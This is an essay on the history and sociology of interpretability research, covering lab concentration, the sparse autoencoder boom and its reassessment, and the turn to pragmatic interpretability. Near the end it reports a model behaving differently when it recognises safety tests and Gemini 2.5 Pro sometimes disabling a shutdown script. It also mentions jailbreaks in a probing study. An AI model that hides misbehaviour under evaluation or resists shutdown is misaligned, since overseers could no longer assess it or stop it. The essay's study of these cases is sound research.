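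The chairs did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from ordinary growth in the field, and some journals are already acting without knowing how much each contributed. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that single-author submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had risen 13-fold in a year. The journal is introducing quotas that will normally limit someone who always submits alone to two papers a year.

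## How concentrated was the field, and how could a few labs steer it?

In 2025, three employers had more than two-thirds of the staff at the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's table. Their share of the whole field was much smaller, because academics and independent researchers worked in many small groups. But frontier labs could influence people they didn't employ, through their models, tools, mentors and jobs. There is good evidence that these routes existed, but much less evidence of how often they changed what someone studied.

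### Where the jobs were

The ten organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had 122 full-time equivalents between them. Anthropic had 40 (33 per cent), and Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce together had 84 (69 per cent).

A top-three share takes no account of how the other seven organisations divided the rest. The Herfindahl index does, because it adds up the square of every organisation's share:

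*H* = Σ *sᵢ*²

where *sᵢ* is the share of people who work at organisation *i*. The index is 1 if everyone works in one place and 1/*n* if *n* organisations are the same size. It is also the chance that two people picked at random have the same employer (if the same person can come up twice). For the ten organisations, it is

(40² + 29² + 15² + 12² + 8² + 5² + 5² + 4² + 2² + 2²) / 122² = 2,948 / 14,884 ≈ 0.20

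A field with five equally large employers would have the same score.

Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so Anthropic accounts for more than half of this figure. The figure depends heavily on McAleese's guess of 40, which covers all of Anthropic's technical safety staff. The figure also leaves out Google DeepMind and most universities. The table below shows how much these choices change the result (own estimates).

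| Who counts | Total | Anthropic's share | Top three | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten organisations | 122 | 33% | 69% | 0.20 |
| The same, with 25 people at Anthropic | 107 | 23% | 64% | 0.17 |
| The ten, plus 15 people at Google DeepMind | 137 | 29% | 61% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus universities and others (low) | 200 | 20% | 42% | 0.09 |
| The same, plus universities and others (high) | 500 | 8% | 17% | 0.02 |

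The figure of 15 people at Google DeepMind is a generous guess, equal to half of McAleese's figure for its safety staff. The last two rows use the broad estimate of 200 to 500 people and assume that everyone not already counted works in a group of five. They also mix full-time equivalents with headcounts. The assumed group size makes little difference. With groups of 12, the index for 500 people would still be only 0.03.

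Anthropic's share of full-time interpretability jobs probably fell as the field grew. In April 2024 its interpretability team believed there were perhaps 50 such jobs worldwide, of which the team had 17, or 34 per cent. Estimates for 2025 put Anthropic's share lower, at 17 to 31 per cent, largely because several start-ups had opened since.

### Whose work others used

Staff numbers are a poor guide to influence, because a team of 17 can publish a method that hundreds of people adopt. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability often focuses on Anthropic's work, and cited 11 follow-ups to the company's first sparse autoencoder paper. They also found that the language model readings in popular tutorials often start with work from 2021 or 2022, around the time of Anthropic's first papers. Someone who learned from these tutorials would start from Anthropic's questions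 and could miss several years of earlier academic research.

Citations show a similar imbalance in AI research more broadly. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

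| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30 per cent of these papers and received 60 per cent of the citations. When Strauss and colleagues looked only at research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Popular topics explain only part of the companies' lead. After adjusting for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

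These figures cover much more than interpretability, and the six universities don't include Harvard, Northeastern or Tel Aviv, which all have interpretability groups. The data omit about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper, so the company's true total is much higher. A citation may also be a criticism or a passing mention.

Researchers outside the major labs also helped set the field's agenda. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, had 29 authors. Only five gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and none gave OpenAI. The others came from universities, non-profits and start-ups.

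### Models, computing power and tools

The labs' most exclusive advantage is access to their own models. Paying customers usually get only a model's output, not the internal activity that interpretability researchers study. Strauss and colleagues say that paid access often leaves out the internals that matter for safety, and that academic partnerships typically come with tight limits and require the company's approval before publication.

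Only a lab's staff and the partners it chooses can study how its best model works. When Anthropic reports a feature in one of its commercial models, outsiders can look for something similar in an open model but can't repeat the experiment. Labs therefore have a great deal of control over research on the most capable systems, but much less over basic questions, such as how induction heads form, which anyone can study in a small model.

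Computing power has a similar effect. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), companies carry out almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, which academic labs can no longer afford on their own. Interpretability experiments are usually far cheaper than training a frontier model, but they cost more on larger models. Anthropic's 100 terabytes of recordings came from a model with only one layer. A university group could afford plenty of interpretability research but would struggle to test whether a method still worked on the largest models.

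Labs that release tools influence what outsiders study by making some projects easier than others. A student who studies a different model instead of using Google DeepMind's free sparse autoencoders may need weeks of preparation. Non-profits also release tools, but these may still depend on a company's model. In 2024, EleutherAI released sparse autoencoders for every layer of a version of Meta's Llama 3.

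### Lab staff as mentors

Labs also reached newcomers through MATS. Figures that Ryan Kidd gave in the discussion under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues imply that about a third of fellows in winter 2023–24 had a mentor at a frontier lab. Mentors had rated how committed each fellow was to reducing the risks of AI. Of the 85 per cent who scored at least six out of ten, 27 per cent had a lab mentor. Among the rest, the proportion was 63 per cent. The overall share is therefore

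0.85 × 27% + 0.15 × 63% ≈ 32%

This figure covers all subjects. In interpretability, the share was at least 36 per cent, because Neel Nanda's stream alone had ten of about 28 fellows.

Mentors have considerable say over what fellows study. MATS says that one large shared stream in its summer 2026 program starts with a session, run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations propose projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they list their preferences. Whoever proposed a project becomes its main mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones. Fellows can also propose their own ideas, but experienced researchers write most of the list they choose from.

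Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind also discusses project ideas with his fellows, and says it is easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda can't take, so two employees of the same lab can consider the same newcomers.

This shows that lab employees shape projects, but not that their employers tell them which projects to propose. Nanda might well choose the same problems at a university, though he would have less access to Google's models.

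### Did fellows choose labs, or did MATS choose people who wanted labs?

The best-known employers could influence newcomers before they meet a mentor, because people have a reason to learn the skills those employers hire for. In early 2024, MATS asked its fellows which organisations they wanted at a career fair, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Akash, the AI policy researcher who thought MATS gave too much weight to interpretability, found this striking. In the discussion of the retrospective, Akash suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere, for example at a government safety institute or a new organisation, and asked whether the result reflected the program's culture. Kidd replied that most fellows worked on subjects where the world's leading teams were at the labs. Interpretability accounted for 44 per cent of fellows, and oversight and control for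 another 17 per cent. He added that the survey covered only who should come to the fair, so it showed little about how many fellows wanted to start something of their own.

Akash found this reasonable but suspected the causation ran both ways. Some people want to work at labs because they like the research there, and others take up that research because they want to work at labs. Akash thought MATS could change the balance through its own selection.

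Nanda acknowledged that he was biased as a Google DeepMind employee, but thought the preference made sense for people in interpretability. He called Anthropic's team "clearly a fantastic option" and named Apollo Research and various academic labs as the main alternatives outside the big companies. He also said that fellows often, but not always, stay in the subject they studied at MATS.

Kidd agreed that money and status probably motivated some fellows. He thought most had better reasons, since mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. Another commenter objected that many of those mentors had chosen lab jobs themselves and were hardly neutral judges. The commenter also thought funders' preference for the kind of research labs do had already skewed the pool of potential fellows.

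The survey can't settle the argument, because MATS had already selected everyone who answered it. Kidd also had data on 1,331 applicants, who were more interested in interpretability than in any other subject. This is some evidence that MATS's selection didn't create the preference, but those applicants may have applied because they knew MATS had many interpretability mentors. Interest was also high outside MATS. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that people about to start research careers were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

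A better test would be to ask people which subjects and employers they preferred before they applied, and again after the program. If those who wanted lab jobs were more likely to switch to the labs' subjects, that would support Akash's suspicion.

### Has industry narrowed AI research?

Researchers have studied industry's influence on AI as a whole in more detail than its influence on interpretability. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers on arXiv by topic and measured how varied they were. One of their three measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is usually written as

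*D* = Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*

where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of two topics and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. The index is high when papers are spread across many unrelated topics. If every pair of topics were at a distance of 1, *D* would equal 1 − *H*, so it is a relative of the Herfindahl index that also considers how different the topics are.

By this measure, the diversity of AI research rose quickly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Papers with company involvement were less diverse than other papers on all three measures. They concentrated on computer vision, language and advertising, and covered health and ethics less. They received about twice as many citations on average, 26 compared with 14. The gap remained about as large when Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and number of institutions.

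Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest research in the data, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities collaborate a great deal with companies, so they may have picked up the companies' interests. Or both may have been quick to adopt methods that worked. Klinger and colleagues say they did not test whether companies caused the field to narrow. They suggest checking whether researchers change topics after they move to a company or start to work with one.

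Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers in AI, according to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Almost 70 per cent of new AI doctorates in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. AI lacks the clear division found in many sciences, where universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. Companies that dominate AI's applications can therefore shape its basic research too.

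A later study used a stricter measure and found less industry involvement. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten conferences. The share with such funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Ahmed and his co-authors had found that 38 per cent of papers at leading conferences had at least one industry author in 2020.

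Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than other research did, though the difference was only about 2 per cent. The recent fall in the share of papers funded by industry may mean that companies publish more on their own websites, as Anthropic's interpretability team does. The data end in 2022, before most of the growth in interpretability, and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

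Strauss and colleagues offer some evidence that universities don't simply copy the labs. Company research on AI safety increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, while bias research became almost entirely academic. If the labs had determined everyone's agenda, we would expect academics to have dropped bias too. The labs may have more influence in interpretability, where they employ so many of the experienced researchers, but nobody seems to have tested this as Klinger and colleagues propose.

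### What concentration made easier

Concentration had advantages for interpretability. When many researchers use the same models and tools, they can compare results directly and build on one another's code. A large team can also build infrastructure once and share it. Eight separate groups of five would each have had to solve Anthropic's data-shuffling problem, or do without experiments of that size.

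Newcomers also benefit from working near experienced people. Nanda thought labs were better than most places for learning technical skills, especially engineering, because they had more talented staff in one place. Kidd pointed out that senior lab researchers could observe a fellow for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them. Both men had an interest in defending the arrangement, but the shortage of qualified supervisors makes their argument plausible.

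Klinger and colleagues found that organisations with more papers generally covered a wider range of topics. This is partly because a group with only a few papers can't cover many topics, but the finding still means that merging small groups wouldn't necessarily reduce variety.

The disadvantages are harder to see while a popular method is doing well. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentration could reduce competition in research itself. Individual researchers have little reason to correct this. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers prefer to improve the leading technology, even when everyone would be better off if some maintained an alternative. The person who maintains the alternative bears the whole burden, while others get most of the benefit. If the leading method turns out to have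 a serious flaw, many projects fail at once and few people know how to use another.

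## Which questions did researchers take up or drop when the labs changed course?

Researchers outside the big labs took up sparse autoencoders soon after Anthropic published its first paper on them in October 2023. Many continued after Google DeepMind cut back its own work on the method in March 2025, and new papers were still coming out in 2026. The labs almost certainly sped up the method's adoption. They probably had less influence on the later doubts about it, because by then several groups had found that simpler tools often did as well or better.

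### Anthropic chose the problem before it had the method

Anthropic changed course in 2022. Its first two major papers on language models were mostly about attention heads. Between the induction heads paper of March 2022 and the sparse autoencoder paper, its website lists seven research articles, excluding short updates. Six are about how features relate to neurons or to the directions in a network's activity (own count). In one of the six, Anthropic tried to change the network so that more of its neurons would correspond to recognisable concepts. Another is the September 2022 analysis of superposition.

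Three months after that analysis, the interim report "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" appeared on the forum LessWrong. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three others posted a full paper in September 2023, a month before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers outside Anthropic were therefore working on the method before Anthropic published its version, but Anthropic had done a lot to popularise the problem they were trying to solve.

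Anthropic's version got more attention. In LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the link to Anthropic's paper has 287 points from readers' votes and the interim report has 149. The two posts have about the same number of comments (21 and 23), so the votes may partly reflect Anthropic's reputation. Neel Nanda posted an open-source replication 18 days after the link to Anthropic's paper went up.

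The larger labs then published a series of papers and tools:

| Date | Development | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sparse autoencoder for a one-layer model | Anthropic |
| April 2024 | "Gated" sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, on GPT-4 | OpenAI |
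| July 2024 | "JumpReLU" sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope, the free collection | Google DeepMind |
| March 2025 | Decision to give the method lower priority | Google DeepMind |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing with a related method | Anthropic |

Most of the new designs tried to improve the same trade-off. A sparse autoencoder should reproduce the model's activity accurately while using few features, so researchers train it to minimise something like

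‖*h(x)* − Σ *αᵢφᵢ*‖² + *c* × (number of active features)

where the first term is the error in the reproduction and *c* sets the price of each extra feature. Early versions penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, which pushed the strengths below their proper values. OpenAI's version keeps only the *k* strongest features. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold.

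MATS fellows and university researchers also took up sparse autoencoders. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, two of Nanda's fellows, developed the version that limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of tests. Researchers trained another free collection of sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1, and others tried the method on radiology reports, image models and search engines.

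An early 2025 paper that tested sparse autoencoders listed about 14 follow-up works from the previous year that improved them, trained large sets of them, built benchmarks or used them to study models (own count). It identified only five studies that had tried them on a practical task and compared the results with an alternative. Three of those studies had good results and two had bad ones.

### A test on 113 datasets

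In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as the practical task because people already use probes, for example to detect signs of unsafe behaviour. They hoped that a probe built from a few recognisable features would be more robust than one trained on a model's raw activity, especially when the data were poor.

They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each one they recorded a language model's activity at the last token and converted it into features with a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope. They scored each feature by

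| average strength on "yes" examples − average strength on "no" examples |

and trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 highest-scoring features. Its rivals were five standard types of classifier trained on the raw activity. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

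With enough methods to choose from, one of them will do best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether someone who picks the method that does best on a validation set would get better results on new test data if sparse autoencoder probes were among the options.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of sparse autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing | Best on validation data for 14 of 113 datasets, but average test score fell slightly |
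| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text or altered names | Often worse than an ordinary linear probe |

A validation set would have been misleading in the last two conditions, so the comparison there was directly with a single ordinary probe. The main results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1.

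In a forum post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. Sparse autoencoders helped them find mislabelled data, for example, but so did simpler methods. The study is good evidence against using the autoencoders of the time as a basis for probes, but much weaker evidence about their other uses, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged.

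Three of its five authors were at MIT. The other two, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were on the Google DeepMind team that was about to cut back its work on the method.

### Google DeepMind's own test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that decision in March 2025, along with results from a single, harder task. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot even when the user disguised them with a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's refusals.

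The probes' training data had 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks added, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that did not appear in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

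Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder lost information that mattered mainly when the inputs changed. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reproduction of the model's activity and compared them with probes trained on the original activity. Using the reproduction lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison with ordinary probes was a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the team had used the autoencoders to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. If the team hadn't discovered this, the ordinary probe might have learned the same shortcut.

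Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They still recommended the method for exploring unexplained behaviour and welcomed research on its known faults.

### What would a fair test look like?

Sam Marks, the former postdoc in David Bau's lab, thought the probing experiments tested the wrong claim, because even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce much better probes. He took the results as evidence against the more general idea that classifiers work better in new situations if they rely on a few understandable concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.

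Another reader made a similar point by supposing that the model has its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the human labels 98 per cent of the time. A sparse autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still score lower than a probe trained on the labels. The reader suggested testing whether features can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

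Nanda replied that the harmful-intent result was only part of his reason for changing his mind. Tests on removing knowledge from models had also gone badly, the features had many known defects, and most of the successes seemed contrived. He thought that if the method were as good as people had hoped, uses for it should be easier to find. That seems reasonable, since the schmarmful objection weakens one experiment but doesn't explain why there had been so few practical successes after a year and a half of intense work.

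*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published at a 2026 conference, avoided the problem of human labels by using artificial data whose true features the researchers already knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This is a serious problem for the research of 2024, which often treated accurate reproduction as a sign of progress. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data.

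### Did papers rise and fall with the labs' decisions?

Nobody seems to have published separate monthly counts of papers on sparse autoencoders, probing and circuit analysis. The arXiv series in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses a search that combines sparse autoencoders and probing with mechanistic interpretability in general. The combined total more than doubled in 2025, so the number of papers on any one method could easily have fallen while the total rose.

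The increase in workshop submissions from 2024 to 2025 may also be partly due to subjects that the earlier call for papers didn't cover. The 2025 call had an "Expanded Scope", according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), and welcomed any work that helps people understand models.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's October 2024 history allows a small comparison of research topics after Anthropic's first paper. Among the 2024 papers it cites as examples of current work, 11 followed up on sparse autoencoders, seven were on circuits, and one used supervised linear probes (own count). Two of the seven circuit papers also relied on sparse autoencoders or a close relative. These counts fit other descriptions of the period, but two experts chose the examples, so they may not represent the whole field. Five of the 11 sparse autoencoder follow-ups came from Anthropic, OpenAI and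 Google DeepMind.

For the period after March 2025, there is only evidence that work continued:

- Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, described the method as promising in the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, and were still revising the survey in September.
- BlackboxNLP, the academic workshop, accepted 28 full papers in 2025. The first on its list, BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, proposes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.
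- In 2026, researchers were still trying to make OpenAI's design more reliable, as in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), and reviewing the method's record in language research, as in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

These papers rule out a general abandonment, but they can't show whether the number fell. Those that appeared in mid-2025 may also have been nearly finished by March.

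### Following the labs, or following a good idea?

Researchers could have taken up sparse autoencoders regardless of who published them. The method was simple, a small version needed little computing power, and the early results looked good. Published research also gave them reasons to doubt the method in 2025. The Kantamneni study came out in February, a month before Google DeepMind's announcement, and Leask, Bussmann and others had just argued that the features were not the model's basic units. Some of these critics had earlier helped improve the method.

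Anthropic's better results explain only part of the timing of the rise. It had tested its features more thoroughly, but its reputation and existing readership probably explain much of the rest. The interim report of December 2022 described the same basic method, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven academic papers on sparse encoding in language research from 2018 to 2023. None of these set off a rush comparable to the one that followed Anthropic's paper.

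A useful comparison would be with a promising method that needed few resources and had no lab behind it, and there may be one. A former MATS participant, commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement, recalled that in 2023 they tested a very simple way to find a concept: subtract the model's average activity on examples without the concept from its average activity on examples with it. The resulting direction worked well for both classifying text and steering the model, according to the commenter, but it ended up as a single figure in another group's paper and, in their view, remained under-explored. This is one person's account of their own work, and other researchers did use similar directions for steering, so it is only weak evidence of what a proper comparison would find.

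Several other observations could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Timing.** A jump in outside papers right after October 2023 would suggest that people were responding to Anthropic's paper. A jump after July 2024 would suggest that cost mattered more, because Gemma Scope made the method much cheaper without making any great new claim for it.
- **People.** If researchers were following the labs, those who had worked with Google DeepMind's team should have left the subject faster after March 2025 than equally well-informed people who had not.
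- **Reasons.** Researchers who changed their minds because of the evidence should have moved to methods that did well in the tests, such as linear probes. Those following a lab would have moved to whatever that lab did next.

Even perfect data could not fully separate the influence of low cost from that of the labs, because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders for free. A student who chose sparse autoencoders because they were free was responding to both.

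One lab's retreat from sparse autoencoders in March 2025 is also a poor test of whether researchers follow the labs, because no other lab retreated. Anthropic published new work with related methods that same month, so someone who kept studying sparse autoencoders afterward could have been ignoring the labs or following Anthropic.

There was some social pressure to drop sparse autoencoders. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people were telling him the method didn't work, implying that he should study something else. He considered this an overcorrection.

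### "When we reinvent probing again"

Many academics thought the newcomers had spent years following one another and ignoring everyone else. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of the complaints from social media. In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov praised a new paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations but said it didn't engage with about five years of earlier work, including better baselines.

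Some of the complaints are easy to verify. For example, Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but two academic groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. ARENA participants use this technique when they replace an attention head's output with its output on another sentence. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back further, to research on sparse coding that dates to 1996.

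According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The induction heads paper supports this because it explained how two attention heads work together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described heads individually. In his guide, Nanda made the vaguer claim that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which an academic could hardly check.

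Each side also had trouble finding the other's work. Many academics didn't know the forums existed, and the forum writers may have taken the academics' absence for lack of interest. Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with specialised venues for language research. One obstacle was a conference policy on posting papers before review, which the organisers later changed.

Ignoring the older work probably hurt the research as well. Around 2018 and 2019, academics found that some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so they began to insist on proper baselines. Sparse autoencoder researchers learned a similar lesson in 2025. Had more of them known the history of probing, they might have compared the method with simple alternatives in 2024, before so many people had worked on it. This is speculation, but the tools for those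 tests were available by July 2024, when Gemma Scope came out, and linear probes were already old.

### Questions that did not depend on the largest labs

Some lines of research had their own leaders outside the three big labs and continued through both the rise and the retreat.

**Causal abstraction** asks when a simple explanation is a faithful summary of a complicated network. Atticus Geiger and others developed the approach for neural networks from 2020 and 2021 onwards, using earlier academic work on causality. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activity that supposedly holds *S* from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from 6 to

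(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the explanation fits. Sparse autoencoders need this kind of test too, because a feature with a convincing label may play no part in the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that advocates of causal abstraction wanted to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the whole path from input to output, but few others had adopted such a strict definition.

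**Developmental interpretability**, the main subject of the non-profit Timaeus, studies how structure forms during training. One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, written *λ*. Imagine changing a trained network's weights slightly and asking how many of the nearby settings perform almost as well. If "almost as well" means within a small error *ε*, the volume of those settings shrinks roughly as

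*V(ε)* ∝ *ε^λ*

With *ε* = 0.01, a coefficient of 2 gives 0.0001 and a coefficient of 3 gives 0.000001, so far fewer settings work when *λ* is higher. Researchers treat *λ* as a measure of how complex the network's solution is. They track it during training, and a sudden change may mark the moment a new structure appears. Labs had also worked on this subject, and the induction heads paper had already described such a change. Academic language researchers had studied training dynamics since at least 2019.

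**Parameter decomposition** was partly a response to the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and his colleagues developed it at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire. A sparse autoencoder breaks up the network's activity, which is the result of a computation. Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights that carry out the computation, so that

*θ* = *P₁* + *P₂* + … + *Pₙ*

where *θ* is the full set of weights and each *Pᵢ* is a simple part. The aim is to find parts such that any one input needs only a few of them. The early experiments used small artificial networks, so whether the method would work on large models was an open question. It is an example of someone who helped to introduce a popular method and then moved to a different one without waiting for a lab to do so.

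These subjects survived, and Barez and colleagues' survey lists developmental research among six main orientations in the field. But they remained fairly small. Timaeus, for example, had far fewer people in 2025 than Anthropic's interpretability team. Academic training, separate funding and commitment to a particular theory were apparently enough to sustain research on a question without a large lab, but not to attract as many people as sparse autoencoders had.

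### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's team later reconsidered much more than sparse autoencoders. Introducing the July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead", because he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what advanced models are thinking. At the end of November, Nanda and his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would choose problems that seemed important for making very capable AI safe.

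The new approach requires what the team calls a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the researcher's real goal. For example, a researcher who wants to detect models with hidden goals could train such a goal into a model and see whether other people can find it. The researcher then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals.

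The team's main example came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, despite the work that had gone into them, did no better than the simple steering vector.

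In another example, which used no interpretability in the usual sense, the team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team readily described its new program as broader than mechanistic interpretability.

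In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 sparse autoencoder research. It had spent months reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be, and had learned far more from practical tasks.

In the post, lab employees openly tried to change what others studied. They called on researchers in industry and academia to join the pragmatic program, and advised that it was much easier to make a large difference by studying reasoning models than sparse autoencoders. The post certainly changed what researchers discussed. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a program for the July 2026 workshop designed to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous workshop had drawn more than 600 people, but it is unknown how many of them changed their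 projects.

Some readers thought the advice would discourage important science. One argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so for theirs. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Members of the Google DeepMind team disagreed about how much undirected research to do, but thought the field was already doing too much of it because researchers enjoy it. A 2026 forum essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objected that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that don't have their extra overhead, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, not necessarily those that produce understanding.

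That objection has some force, because a proxy task can reward the wrong thing. But the older approach had the same problem. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders were already competing on how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, and that score was even less connected to anything people wanted to do.

Another commenter, who had excluded interpretability from a 2021 list of safety problems and felt vindicated, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah for the dominance of the ambitious approach. This account is hostile, but it raises the possibility that people follow a lab's agenda because they admire the person who sets it, rather than for jobs or computing power.

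Anthropic continued to trace circuits. Its 2025 work, which produced the Dallas example, used cross-layer transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict a component's output from its input. It can therefore replace part of the computation, which lets researchers follow a chain of features from the question to the answer. Google DeepMind had included transcoders among the methods it considered unlikely to transform the field. One commenter who shared its doubts still liked the new papers because they treated the features as useful approximations and no longer as the model's true units.

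The division between the two companies is less sharp than the labels suggest. Google DeepMind cited work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic as a model of pragmatism. Lindsey differs from Nanda mainly on method. He prefers to explore a model freely and use an objective task only at the end, to check his findings. Google DeepMind still recommended sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

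In October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned that the AI safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its researchers and money with it, though they expected others to continue. By late 2026, one leading team had turned away from the original goal, but the wider field had not. Researchers were still testing Anthropic's style of circuit tracing, as in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026).
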